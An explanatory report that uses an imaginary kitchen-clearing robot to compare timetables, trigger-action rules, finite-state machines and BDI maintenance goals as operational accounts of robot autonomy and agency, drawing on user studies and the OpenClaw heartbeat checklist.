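# Operational definitions of agency and autonomy for household robots and other AI systems

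## One household robot and three explanations of what it does

Household robots do domestic work, such as vacuuming floors, folding laundry or loading dishwashers. Manufacturers and journalists call many of them autonomous, and people often say that such a robot plans, has goals or learns what its owners like. In robotics, autonomy mainly means doing a task without a person taking over, correcting or rescuing the robot. Agency is the degree to which behaviour is well explained as the pursuit of a goal. Both words are easy to apply loosely because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

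An imaginary robot, somewhat more capable than real ones, has cleared the kitchen at 20:00 on 14 evenings in a row. Each time there were plates by the sink, a pan on the hob and crumbs on the counter, and nobody helped. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, split "clean a kitchen" into loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning and storing items, and removing visible debris from the cooking surfaces. In February 2026 they found robots that managed parts of this but none that managed all of it. Later that year the Grid Robotics group (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, still knew of no robot that had held a standing role in an unstructured setting without human repair. Companies nonetheless sell robots for nearly this use. For example, 1X, which makes humanoid robots, invites buyers of its *NEO* to give the robot a list of chores and schedule a time for them.

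Perhaps the imaginary robot is following a timetable, and its software starts a fixed sequence of actions at 20:00. The robot may well use its cameras to find each plate, but no step in the program checks whether the kitchen needs clearing.

The robot may have a standing goal, a condition to keep true over time, such as "the kitchen is clean at night". Since nobody can check "clean" directly, the software also has a checklist: no dishes in the sink, nothing on the counters, hob wiped, dishwasher running. At 20:00 the robot goes down the list and acts on the items that fail.

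The robot may instead be acting on a learned objective. Over the preceding months, its software used the owners' praise, complaints and corrections to estimate how much they like the kitchen left in different states at different times of day. Nobody gave it a written definition of a clean kitchen. The robot takes whichever action scores best on that estimate. A complaint next week would change the estimate, and perhaps the robot's behaviour.

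Written as rules for when to clear the kitchen, the explanations look like this:

- timetable: clear if the clock reads 20:00;
- standing goal with checklist: clear if the clock reads 20:00 and at least one item on the list fails;
- learned objective: clear if the estimated score for clearing now is higher than the estimated score for leaving things alone.

On all 14 evenings, the clock read 20:00 and items on the list failed. If the owners like a dirty kitchen cleared at that hour, and the robot's estimate had settled on this before the first evening, clearing also had the higher score. All three rules then give "clear" on all 14 evenings. The record is evidence against some other explanations, such as that the robot starts work at random, but it doesn't help us choose among these three, and another month of the same wouldn't either. Somebody would have to change the situation, for example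 by washing up before the robot starts. A later section calls this kind of deliberate test a probe.

### What an operational definition adds

An operational definition specifies which observation or measurement decides whether a word applies. The idea goes back to a practical problem faced by the physicist Percy Bridgman. His Harvard laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to work out what "pressure" could mean where no instrument could measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts his best-known example, which is length. A person measures a table with a ruler, but infers the distance to the moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Bridgman concluded that the two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have separate names. He allowed a shared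 name where both procedures can be carried out and their results agree.

Bridgman also wrote that a concept is nothing more than its set of operations, a doctrine that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard as extreme and outmoded. But operational definitions are still useful without the doctrine, because two people who disagree about whether a robot is autonomous can't settle the question until each has said what they would look at to decide.

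IEEE Spectrum asked Jenna Reher, an engineer at the humanoid robot company Figure, what "fully autonomous" meant in a video of a robot moving bins. Reher answered by describing a procedure in which the team put the robot on the ground and hit go, with no other user input. The timetable robot in the kitchen passes that test but fails Rivière and Denain's, which counts only systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act without human control, and excludes robots that follow scripted routines. (For software agents, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.) The same machine, on the same 14 evenings, is therefore autonomous by Reher's test and not by Rivière and Denain's, though nobody disputes the facts about the kitchen.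 By Bridgman's standard these are different concepts, and they do not even meet his condition for sharing a name, because the tests give different results for a case to which both apply.

Settling on one sense is still not enough to compare robots. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presented a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, through 61 actions, with no human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that error rates and the number of attempts behind the footage were missing. Such a video could show a robot that succeeded on its only try or one that succeeded once in fifty tries.

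A later test by the same company is more useful. According to Grid Robotics, Figure reported 56% whole-task success in 30 homes that the robot had not seen before, and counted every run that required a safety intervention as a failure. The result has a denominator and a rule for counting failures, so a competitor could in principle repeat the test and compare results. Such a rule matters a good deal for products like NEO. 1X describes the robot as working autonomously by default, but owners can also schedule a company expert to guide it through chores it does not know. Without an agreed definition, a manufacturer whose expert guided the robot on two of 14 evenings could choose whether to report a score of 14 or 12.

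The imaginary robot scores 14 out of 14 for autonomy in the main robotics sense. It gets the same score under all three explanations, so at least on this definition, how autonomous a robot is and what mechanism drives it are separate questions.

### The view from outside and the program inside

The mechanism question calls for two more terms. A robot's policy is whatever maps what it has observed so far to its next action. If the history up to time *t* consists of the robot's observations and its own past actions,

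$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

then the policy is the function π in

$$a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

If a robot acts partly at random, π gives a probability for each action. Every robot has a policy in this sense, even one that runs on a timetable, whose decision to start depends only on the clock. The definition does not depend on how the robot computes the function, so a lookup table, a hand-written program and a neural network could all implement the same policy.

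An objective is the condition or quantity that a robot's actions are selected to bring about. It is a condition for the robot with the checklist (the kitchen passes every item) and a quantity for the robot with the learned objective (the estimated score).

The timetable robot is hard to classify. A programmer chose its actions to produce a clean kitchen, but chose them only once, before the robot arrived. While the robot works, it never compares an action with the state of the kitchen it is supposed to produce. An owner may still find "it is trying to keep the kitchen clean" a useful summary, and for 14 evenings the summary predicts the robot's behavior well. The formal measures in a later section try to quantify how far such success should count as agency.

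An observer in the kitchen sees only samples of the policy, a set of histories and the actions that followed them. Observation can never distinguish two programs that give the same action for every possible history. The three explanations of the kitchen robot differ only for histories that have not yet come up, so further observation could distinguish them.

The alternative is to inspect the program. In hand-written software, an engineer can identify the right explanation in minutes by finding a scheduler entry, a list of conditions, or a table of scores with a routine that updates it. A large neural network is harder to inspect because it may have billions of numerical weights, none of which is labelled with a goal such as "clean kitchen".

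Grid Robotics proposes something in between. Because researchers use labels such as "planner", "embodied brain" and "System 2" inconsistently, it classifies components by the decisions they make instead. A robot's high-level decision-maker must decide both how to proceed (which subgoal and skill come next, or whether to retry, ask or stop) and whether the last step worked. Researchers must be able to identify both kinds of decision from outside the component, either from its output or through a controlled experiment in which they replace the component and see what changes. A program that puts skills in order but never checks their effects meets only the first requirement. This test is an operational definition in the sense above, applied to part of a robot instead of the whole.

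### The layers of a current home robot

Such component-by-component questions come up because current home robots are built in layers, usually called System 2, System 1 and System 0 (S2, S1 and S0) from the top down.

The top layer is a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad range of text, images and other data for many uses. It interprets a request, selects the next step and assesses whether the last one worked. In the Grid Robotics scheme, it does this together with a harness, software that assembles the model's input, stores memories and plans, gives access to skills and checks results. The next layer contains the skills, such as grasping, navigation, object detection and motion planning, some of which are learned while others are ordinary programs. The lowest layer is the body controller, which keeps the robot balanced and its joints on target.

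The layers run at very different speeds. Grid Robotics gives roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles a second for body control, while one of the most capable general models at the top may need from several seconds to tens of seconds for a single decision. In Figure's Helix 02, the middle layer sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and a controller beneath it runs at 1,000 cycles a second. That controller is a neural network with 10 million parameters, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Robots without foundation models can also have layers that run at different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose 3D map updates about twice a second, while its trajectory planner updates ten times a second and its flight controller 200 times.

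Much of the middle layer now consists of vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) defines them as models that map observations and textual descriptions to robotic actions. In the kitchen, the input might be a camera image and the words "put the mug in the top rack", and the output a stream of arm and gripper movements. A VLA is a policy in the sense defined earlier, with the instruction as one of its observations. A robot can have policies at more than one layer, so "the robot's policy" can be ambiguous unless the layer is specified. For example, *τ0-VLA* (Cai et al., 2026) combines a high-level policy that has a memory with a low-level policy that moves the robot.

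Suppose the top layer selects the mug as the next object to handle. It calls a grasping skill, the skill produces joint targets, and the body controller follows them. The skill then reports success. Grid Robotics distinguishes whether the lower layer accepted the request, whether execution has ended, whether the physical effect occurred, and whether that effect is what the user wanted. In the group's example, the grasp runs exactly as commanded but misses, and the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. If the top layer relied on the skill's report, the robot would go on to the placing step without holding the cup.

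How the layers communicate affects how much an outsider can learn. In Hi Robot, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes it, the upper model writes each subgoal in ordinary language, which an engineer can read in a log, and a VLA carries it out. In Figure's *Helix*, the 2025 predecessor of Helix 02, the upper model passes down a list of numbers with no agreed meaning outside the network. Grid Robotics does not count that upper model as a decision-maker under its definition unless replacement experiments show that it is one. Even when a log is readable, the subgoals in it may not be what moved the arm. Grid Robotics cites a study in which the lower model of a layered VLA made too little use of the plans it received.

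Because the kitchen robot has layers, its owner may not have to choose a single explanation. A timetable in the phone app can start the robot at 20:00. The harness can hold the checklist, and the foundation model can go through it with the cameras and skip the items that pass. The robot's memory can hold an estimate, built up from past corrections, of whether this household counts a pan left to soak as mess. A learned grasping skill would not be enough to provide this estimate, because a network can learn from demonstrations how to pick up a pan without estimating anything about what the owners want. The timetable then determines when work begins, the checklist determines which jobs the robot does, and the learned estimate determines what counts as finished. Since a different mechanism controls each of these, an observer has to test them one at a time.

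## Scheduled routines and triggers

A household robot's schedule is usually a rule in an app. *Privacy Leakage in Smart Homes and Its Mitigation* (2019) explains that when an event arrives, most apps on SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, check whether all the conditions hold at that moment and, if they do, carry out the action. Programmers call this an event-condition-action rule. To predict what such a rule will do, an owner needs to know what the software senses, when it evaluates the condition, what it then executes, and what ends the action, which written rules often leave out.

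A clock trigger depends only on the software's own clock. One set for eight o'clock fires whether or not anybody has cooked, so it carries no information about the kitchen. An event trigger, such as "the kitchen door opens", does carry such information, but it needs a sensor, which can miss a real opening or report one that never happened.

### Events and states

*Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) defines an event as an instantaneous signal and a state as a condition that is true or false at any given time. "The door opens" is an event and "the door is open" is a state, so they produce different rules. Software that misses an event cannot react to it later. A state lasts, so the software can check it at any time, but the rule has to specify whether the action starts once, when the state begins, or at any time while the state holds.

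When a rule combines an event and a state, as in "if the doorbell rings and it is between 3:00 and 5:00 pm", it runs when the event occurs, provided the state holds at that moment. Two states combine to form another state, but a rule that requires two events at the same instant, such as the doorbell ringing and the sun setting, will almost never run.

Huang and Cakmak also separate actions by how they end. Sending an email finishes immediately. Brewing coffee takes a few minutes and finishes by itself, and the machine can't start a second pot in the meantime. Switching on a light is a sustained action, which lasts until something reverses it. Clearing a kitchen is more like brewing coffee, although it may include sustained actions. If the robot switches on the lamp over the sink, for example, a later step has to switch it off.

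### One rule on four evenings

The timetable of the imaginary kitchen robot could look like this:

- WHEN the clock reaches 20:00
- WHILE the robot is on its dock with at least 40% charge
- DO load the dishwasher, wipe the hob, wipe the counters, start the dishwasher
- END after the last step, or at 21:00 if steps remain

The software evaluates the WHILE line only once, at 20:00. If it kept evaluating the line, the robot would cancel its own routine when it left the dock to do the work. This is still a scheduled routine because the condition tests whether the robot is ready, not the state of the kitchen. If the WHILE line tested whether there were dishes in the sink, the rule would contain a one-item checklist.

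On an ordinary evening, the robot is on its dock with 90% charge at 20:00, and it works through the steps until 20:40.

On another evening, a software update restarts the robot at 19:58, and it is not running again until 20:03. It misses the 20:00 trigger, so the dishes stay in the sink until the next day. A charge of 38% at 20:00 has the same result, even if the battery reaches 40% six minutes later, because nothing triggers another check. A programmer could fix both cases by replacing the event with the state "it is between 20:00 and 21:00 and the robot has not yet cleared today". The robot then has to record whether it has cleared that day.

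The rule can also fire twice, which is harmless when the action is "turn the light on" but not when it is a cleaning run. Suppose the clock reaches 20:00, and one second later a network time correction sets it back to 19:59:55, so that it soon reaches 20:00 again. The robot is still in its dock both times, so the condition holds and the software queues two runs. At 20:40 the robot starts over, wipes surfaces it has just wiped and interferes with a running dishwasher. If the correction had come two minutes later, the dock condition would have blocked the second run, although nobody wrote the condition for that purpose.

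Finally, the owners eat out and leave the kitchen clean. The time and battery level are as usual, so the routine starts. The robot's cameras detect no plates, so the loading step ends at once, but the robot still wipes the clean hob and counters and runs the empty dishwasher.

### How people read these rules

Owners write many of these rules themselves, so it matters whether the software does what they expect. Huang and Cakmak showed written rules to 60 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, and asked when each action would happen. About half of the respondents had never programmed. Respondents expected the action to start as soon as the event occurred in 75.8% of answers about single-event rules, but as soon as the state became true in only 36.7% of answers about single-state rules. They agreed much more about rules that combined one event with one state,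 where 85% of answers matched the logical reading.

They also disagreed about whether the lights would turn off again. According to 56% of answers, lights turned on by an event would stay on, compared with 33% for lights turned on by a state, as in "if it is raining, turn the lights on". Many people evidently expect a house to undo an action once the reason for it has passed, but these rules do not do this.

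In a second study, 42 people built rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT ("if this then that"), a popular service for such automations. One task was to have the system send an email on days when the participant got to work on time for a 9:00 start. Half of the participants combined two events, arriving at work and the clock turning 9:00, which fails for anyone who arrives early. Twelve people wrote a rule that works. Nine of them combined the clock turning 9:00 with the state "I am currently at work", and three wrote something like "if I arrive at work and it is between 8:00 and 9:00 am". In another task, the thermostat was to stay off unless it was below 40°F outside. Thirty-three people wrote the rule that turns the heating on, but only six wrote both that rule and one to turn it off again.

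Some of this comes from ambiguity in the rules rather than error by the readers. Huang and Cakmak stipulated what each kind of trigger logically means, but in ordinary English "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm" can be read as allowing a start at 3:30. The missing thermostat rule is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because participants in that task knew the result they were supposed to produce.

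In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) dealt with the ambiguity by describing the different ways these systems can treat time and assigning each of 153 participants to one of them. The participants saw ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug from one of ten classes involving control flow, timing or mistaken expectations. For most of the classes, the bug made it harder for participants to predict what the rule would do, even though its treatment of time was fixed.

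Later work has mostly looked for better wording. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found some evidence that people get better at spotting unsuitable rules when somebody explains how the software evaluates and activates them. A second, observational study suggested that using WHEN for events and WHILE for states, as in the evening rule above, helps people distinguish between the two.

In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao and colleagues (2023) studied 11 people with no programming experience. According to Andrao's doctoral thesis, the participants, all native Italian speakers, completed rules for 24 household scenarios by choosing among five conjunctions and three verb forms. In the two scenarios involving rain, "keep the umbrella open" calls for a state, because the action should last as long as the rain, while "close the window immediately" calls for an event. Andrao and colleagues concluded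 that, in addition to careful wording, the system's own model of the home must represent the distinction between states and events. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still described non-programmers as often confusing the two.

These studies concern lights, heating and coffee, and most participants answered questions about homes they did not live in. The owner of a real kitchen robot would see what happened at 20:00 and could correct the rule. But over a week of ordinary evenings, the owner would not notice a misreading that matters only after a restart or a dinner out.

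### One cue, different phases

A single rule responds to a cue the same way whenever its condition holds, but the right response often depends on what the robot is doing. If someone walks into the kitchen while the robot's arm is moving, the robot should stop, but if it is sitting on its dock, it doesn't need to do anything.

A finite-state machine handles this by keeping track of where the robot is in its work. It consists of a finite set of phases, a set of events, and a table that gives the next phase and the action for each pair:

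$$(q_{t+1}, a_t) = \delta(q_t, e_t).$$

Here *q* is the phase, *e* the event and *a* the action. (The usual word for a phase is "state", but it refers to the program and not to a condition of the room such as an open door.) In terms of the policy defined earlier, the machine reduces the whole history of observations and actions to one item, the current phase. For the kitchen robot the table might be:

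| Phase | Clock reaches 20:00 | Someone enters | Kitchen empties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | start work; go to Clearing | nothing | nothing |
| Clearing | nothing | stop the arm; go to Paused | nothing |
| Paused | nothing | nothing | resume; go to Clearing |
| Done | nothing | announce that the dishwasher is running | nothing |

The last step of the routine moves the machine from Clearing to Done, and it returns to Waiting at midnight. The same cue, a person entering, now has different effects in different phases. The table also prevents the double firing, because the robot is already in Clearing when 20:00 occurs the second time, so it does nothing.

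It does not help with the missed trigger or the clean kitchen, because the phase records what the robot has done and contains no information about the dishes. It also responds to the event of somebody entering the kitchen, not to the state of somebody being there. If somebody is already in the kitchen at 20:00, the robot starts moving its arm near them.

### A robot that waits for a person to finish

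*Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that starts acting in response to an event nobody intends as a command. A person at a table lays out number blocks to make a sum, such as "2 + 3 =", and the robot should add the 5 without being told to.

A finite-state machine tracks the person through three phases: before the event, human action, and after the event. The software counts the person as having started when movement in the camera image stays above one threshold, and as having finished when movement drops below another and the scene is stable. It then sends one still image from before the action and one from after it to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. The model outputs a list of actions, which can contain only *pick*, *place* and *wait*.

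The experiment had 40 trials. In 20 of them the right block was available, and the robot completed the equation in 19. In the remaining one, the model decided correctly but the arm hit neighbouring blocks. In the other 20 trials no available block was right, so the robot should have waited, which it did in 12. Liu and colleagues also ran a version that ignored events and queried the model periodically with short sequences of video frames. It succeeded in 13 of the solvable trials and 7 of the unsolvable ones. Telling the model to complete the equation and giving it a single picture of the finished scene led to success in 19 solvable trials and 8 unsolvable ones.

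Seven months later, *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the same group's revised system on more varied tasks. The robot also sorted fruit and vegetables onto mats, and fetched a potato when the person put down a peeler. It responded appropriately in 95.0% of 120 events, including 7.5% in which it asked the person a question and then responded correctly.

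When the researchers replaced the event trigger with queries at fixed intervals, the figure fell to 27.5% for one query every two seconds and 31.7% for one every second. They attribute the drop to pictures that often caught the person halfway through a movement, which left the plan out of date before the arm could carry it out. With a query every second, the robot got none of the sorting tasks right but 86.7% of the peeler tasks.

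This is good evidence for waiting until a person has finished when somebody keeps moving things on the table. It is much weaker evidence for waiting in a kitchen that nobody has touched between dinner and 20:00, where periodic checks of a list can work well.

The revised event monitor is also designed to prevent double firing. It compares successive height maps of the table and registers an interaction when its measure of change stays above 0.010. It registers the end when the measure stays below 0.008 for 0.7 seconds, and any new disturbance returns it to the interaction phase. Someone who pauses briefly while holding a block therefore triggers one event, not two. If the monitor then finds that nothing on the table has changed, it returns to the start without calling the model. The researchers saw no false calls to the model and no events split in two.

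### What a trigger leaves undecided

So far, "trigger" has meant something that starts a behaviour. Programmers and roboticists also use the word, or the idea, in other ways, which affects what a robot's owner can conclude from "the trigger fired".

In belief-desire-intention programming, a program represents what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. In AgentSpeak, a language of this kind that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, every plan begins with a triggering event followed by a context, much like the event and condition of a household rule. But the triggering event can be internal, such as a new belief ("there is a pan on the hob") or a new goal ("get the counter clear") that another plan has just produced. When several plans share a triggering event, their contexts determine which of them apply. The same goal could lead to loading the dishwasher if it is open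 and to stacking plates beside it if it is running.

An event monitor can also interrupt work already under way. In the layered design of *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the monitor runs alongside the slow foundation model and tracks the user, the robot's body and the room at a high rate. If a person steps into the workspace, the monitor can stop or slow the robot by a predefined safety rule, without waiting for the model. If the user calls out "not the red cup, the blue one" during a grasp, the monitor interrupts the model, which has to cancel the grasp and plan again. After requesting the cancellation, the software must confirm that the arm has stopped and is in a suitable holding position before the next action starts. The robot's memory also has to distinguish events from states. The record that the cup was grasped stays true even after the robot has let go, so the next step depends on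 whether the cup is still held.

In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) describe biological reflexes in which a measured value leaves its setpoint and triggers a fixed reaction, as when blood pressure rises and the body lowers it again. They use "autonomy" to mean working out which tasks need doing, and when and where, which differs from this report's main sense of the word. In their view, a robot vacuum's autonomy lies in replacing the owner's direction about when and where to vacuum. If the vacuum runs on a timer set by its owner, the owner still decides when it vacuums.

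Ferreira (2026) generalizes this point in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. Before an assistant works out how to do a task, something has to determine whether anything should be done now, when, and in what mode, such as acting, asking, waiting or deliberately holding back. Ferreira calls this the activation problem and argues that a trigger alone does not solve it. When a timer launches the clearing routine, the owner has already settled these questions by writing the rule. Ferreira contrasts this with a tick that only wakes the system to assess the situation. A robot woken this way at 20:00 might find guests still at the table and put the job off.

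In Ferreira's formal version, each commitment *i* that the situation calls for has a readiness λ, and it can lead to behaviour only when

$$\lambda_{i,t} > \vartheta_t.$$

The threshold ϑ generally rises when an interruption would be very disruptive, an action would be risky or the evidence is uncertain, and falls when the matter is urgent or inaction could cause harm. Passing the threshold only leads the system to consider whether to act, and it may still do nothing.

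The paper reports no experiments and leaves the calculation of readiness and threshold to whoever builds a system, so it gives no evidence that a robot designed this way would interrupt people less or help them more. The experiments by Liu and colleagues do support the narrower point that a robot must still decide whether to act after a well-timed trigger. Their October tests included 60 events in which no help was possible, such as a person putting down a scoop when nothing on the table could be scooped. The robot should have waited, but it picked something up in 23.3% of these cases, and in 50.0% when it was given an explicit instruction.

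Ferreira's account also makes a robot's inaction hard to interpret from outside. If the kitchen robot is still on its dock at 20:05, it may have decided to hold back, its readiness may never have reached the threshold, or it may have missed the timer. Ferreira accepts that an observer can tell a decision to hold back from a threshold never reached only if the system exposes a record of those evaluations.

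## Standing goals and the checklists that serve them

The timetable robot wipes a clean hob because its program doesn't describe the result the wiping is meant to achieve. A goal supplies that description, so a robot with a goal can compare it with the state of the kitchen and skip unnecessary work.

### Goals that end and goals that stay

*Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes two main types of goal in belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. An agent adopts an achievement goal to bring about a state, such as "the plates are in the dishwasher", and drops the goal once the state holds. A maintenance goal, or standing goal, is a condition that the agent tries to keep true indefinitely. The paper's example is a Mars rover that should always have enough charge to drive back to its base. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour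 in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Collier and colleagues, 2026) still uses this distinction, describing every plan in a BDI program as having a goal either to achieve or to maintain.

Harland and colleagues write the two types as

$$\text{achieve}(k, S, F) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{maintain}(k, m, S, F).$$

The goal applies in context *k* and has failed if condition *F* holds. In an achievement goal, *S* is the state to reach. In a maintenance goal, *m* is the condition to keep true, and *S* describes when the goal is no longer relevant. For the kitchen robot, *k* could be "it is night", *m* could be "every item on the checklist passes", and *S* could be "the owners have moved out".

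*On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) adds the perform goal, which succeeds as soon as one of its plans finishes. Suppose the robot loads five plates and a sixth slides back into the sink. With a perform goal, the robot has succeeded, because it finished the loading plan. With an achievement goal, it checks the sink after the plan finishes, finds the plate and looks for another plan. With a maintenance goal, it would also deal with a mug that somebody leaves in the sink an hour later, if it checks the sink again. The timetable robot's goal is closest to a perform goal.

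### Acting after the failure or before it

Most of the time, a maintenance goal requires no action. In the scheme used by Harland and colleagues, the agent monitors *m*, and if it comes to believe that *m* is false, it adopts a recovery goal, which is an ordinary achievement goal with *m* as its target. Once *m* holds again, the agent drops the recovery goal and returns to monitoring. This is reactive maintenance. In proactive maintenance, the agent also predicts whether *m* will stay true, and it adopts a preventive goal while there is still nothing to repair. The agent acts when it believes

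$$\neg m \;\;\text{(reactive)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \wedge \pi(\neg m) \;\;\text{(proactive)},$$

where π(¬*m*) means that the agent predicts *m* will become false unless it does something.

Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, describe a Mars robot with a reactive maintenance goal of keeping its fuel above a threshold. Each time the fuel drops below the threshold, the goal becomes active and the robot refuels. Almost all belief-desire-intention platforms at the time supported only reactive maintenance goals.

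Reactive maintenance works for fuel only because the threshold is well above empty. A robot that waited until "there is fuel in the tank" became false could no longer drive to the pump. The designer who sets the threshold at 20% assumes in advance that this is enough to get back from anywhere. A proactive robot instead predicts how much fuel its next trip will need. In a scenario by Thangarajah and colleagues, a rescue robot has 30 minutes of battery life left and expects to need at least 15 minutes to reach its search area. The return trip could take just as long, leaving no time to search, so the robot recharges first.

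*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) lists maintaining a room's temperature among the tasks a user can give an agent. A thermostat can do this reactively or predictively. An ordinary thermostat reacts by switching the heating on when the room falls below, say, 19°C, so the room stays too cold until the radiators have warmed up. A thermostat with a weather forecast and a record of how fast the house loses heat could switch the heating on earlier and avoid the dip, but it would waste fuel on days when the forecast was wrong. Harland and colleagues likewise expect prediction to be imperfect and to extend only a limited way into the future.

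### Inspect, select, repair, verify

A robot with several conditions to maintain needs a procedure for going through them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such a procedure for an agent's own operating conditions. A module checks them continuously, and if one no longer holds, it looks up or works out a set of goals that could restore it. It removes those that are not feasible or not permitted, and passes on the one with the greatest value. (The paper calls this the proactive module, although acting on a condition that has already failed is reactive maintenance in the sense above. The module becomes proactive if one of the conditions is itself a prediction of failure.)

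The same steps work for a kitchen, but the checklist from the first section needs some editing. "Dishwasher running" was harmless with dirty dishes every evening, but in a clean kitchen the item fails, and the robot would run an empty machine. If the robot checked every half hour, it would also start the dishwasher again after each cycle. "Hob wiped" is a record of an action, so it can be true of a hob that somebody has used since. A better list describes the kitchen:

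- no dishes in the sink;
- nothing on the counters that belongs elsewhere;
- no visible residue on the hob;
- no dirty dishes in a dishwasher that is switched off.

At 20:00 the robot inspects all four conditions. Suppose the first three fail. The robot starts with the sink, because the dishwasher should not start before the dishes are in it. The sink could be cleared by loading the dishwasher, washing the dishes by hand or asking an owner to do it. The robot can't wash by hand, and the owners have told it not to interrupt their evening, so it loads the dishwasher. It then takes a new picture of the sink to verify the repair and rechecks the whole list, because one repair can undo another, as when crumbs from the counter land on the hob. The fourth condition now fails because the dishwasher is loaded but hasn't been started, so the robot starts it.

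If the owners have left everything clean, all four items pass and the robot does no cleaning. It may still have to leave its dock to check them, since a camera on the dock can't see into the sink.

### A checklist in a deployed agent

OpenClaw is a software agent that people can message through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can watch an inbox or a calendar for them. For much of 2026 it had a checklist of this kind, called the heartbeat. As of July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a timer ran the language model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic login methods. OpenClaw sent the model a fixed instruction to read a short file, follow it strictly and not repeat old tasks from earlier conversations. The example file has three items: look for anything urgent in the inboxes, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending,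 and write down what is missing if a task is blocked.

If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed code word. OpenClaw removed the code word and, if the remaining text was short, discarded that too, so the user saw nothing. If the checklist file existed but contained no items, OpenClaw skipped the check to save the cost of calling the model. If there was no file, the check went ahead and the model decided what to do.

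OpenClaw had a separate scheduler for work that had to happen at a particular time. It ran in the ordinary program and not inside the model, as OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains, and it kept its jobs through a restart. A user could set a reminder for a given minute or a summary for 07:00 every day, an example given in OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. Such a job started at its set time whether or not anything had happened overnight. The heartbeat's timing was less exact, because OpenClaw postponed it for other work and retried it later.

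The two features have since merged. Version 2026.8.1 of OpenClaw grouped scheduled work under the name Automations and stopped reading timed tasks from the checklist file. By late November 2026, OpenClaw had retired the separate heartbeat feature and converted existing heartbeats into ordinary automation jobs, as its *Heartbeat migration* describes. A new installation comes with one job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent is idle and skips an empty checklist. The checklist is a private note attached to the job. The model can still finish without sending a message.

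The same scheduler now starts both the 07:00 summary and the half-hourly check. The summary job always writes a summary, but the check leads to action only if something on the list needs it. An engineer who finds an entry for 20:00 in the kitchen robot's scheduler therefore has not yet shown that the robot merely follows a timetable, because the entry may serve a standing goal by setting when the robot checks. If the robot checks only once a day, an outside observer also can't distinguish the standing goal from an achievement goal that the robot adopts afresh every evening.

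### How long a spill waits

Checking at intervals means that a robot finds out late. Suppose it inspects the kitchen every *T* minutes, and somebody spills milk at a random moment. If *U* is the time since the last inspection, every value of *U* between 0 and *T* is equally likely, and the spill waits

$$W = T - U, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad E[W] = \frac{T}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad W \le T.$$

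With a check every 30 minutes, spilled milk goes undetected for 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. With one check a day, the average is 12 hours. Reaching the spill and wiping it up takes additional time.

This assumes that every inspection takes place and finds the spill. If each one fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average becomes

$$E[W] = \frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

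A robot that overlooks a quarter of spills, or skips a quarter of its checks because it is busy, takes 25 minutes on average instead of 15, and there is no longer a firm upper limit.

More frequent checks shorten the wait but use more tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In spring 2026, OpenClaw estimated that a heartbeat check carrying the full conversation history used around 100,000 tokens. At one check every 30 minutes, that is around 4.8 million tokens a day, mostly to find that nothing needs doing. Starting each check without the history reduced this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per check, or at most 240,000 a day.

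Molina notes that an agent in a changing environment must observe it often enough for its task. In a kitchen, the interval depends on how quickly a problem gets worse. A robot can leave crumbs until evening, but 15 minutes is too long to leave water running onto the floor, so detecting leaks requires a sensor and an event trigger. The periodic check is still a useful backup because it can find the water even if the sensor missed the start of the leak.

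### Where checklists go wrong

The robot looks after only what is on the list. If the owners leave the fridge door open, the four kitchen items can all pass while the food spoils. A general item such as "anything else that looks wrong" would cover the fridge, but the owners would depend on the model's judgement and find it harder to predict what the robot will do. OpenClaw's example file has an item of this kind, since the model has to decide what counts as "urgent".

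An item can also outlast the reason for it. A couple with a baby might add "six sterilised bottles on the shelf by 20:00", and a year later the robot would still be sterilising bottles. The relevance condition *S* is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to write it and the robot has to be able to detect whether it holds. A later section covers when a robot should give up a goal. In July 2026, OpenClaw suggested telling the agent to replace a stale checklist with a better one. This saves the user work, but it also lets the agent rewrite the list that determines what it does.

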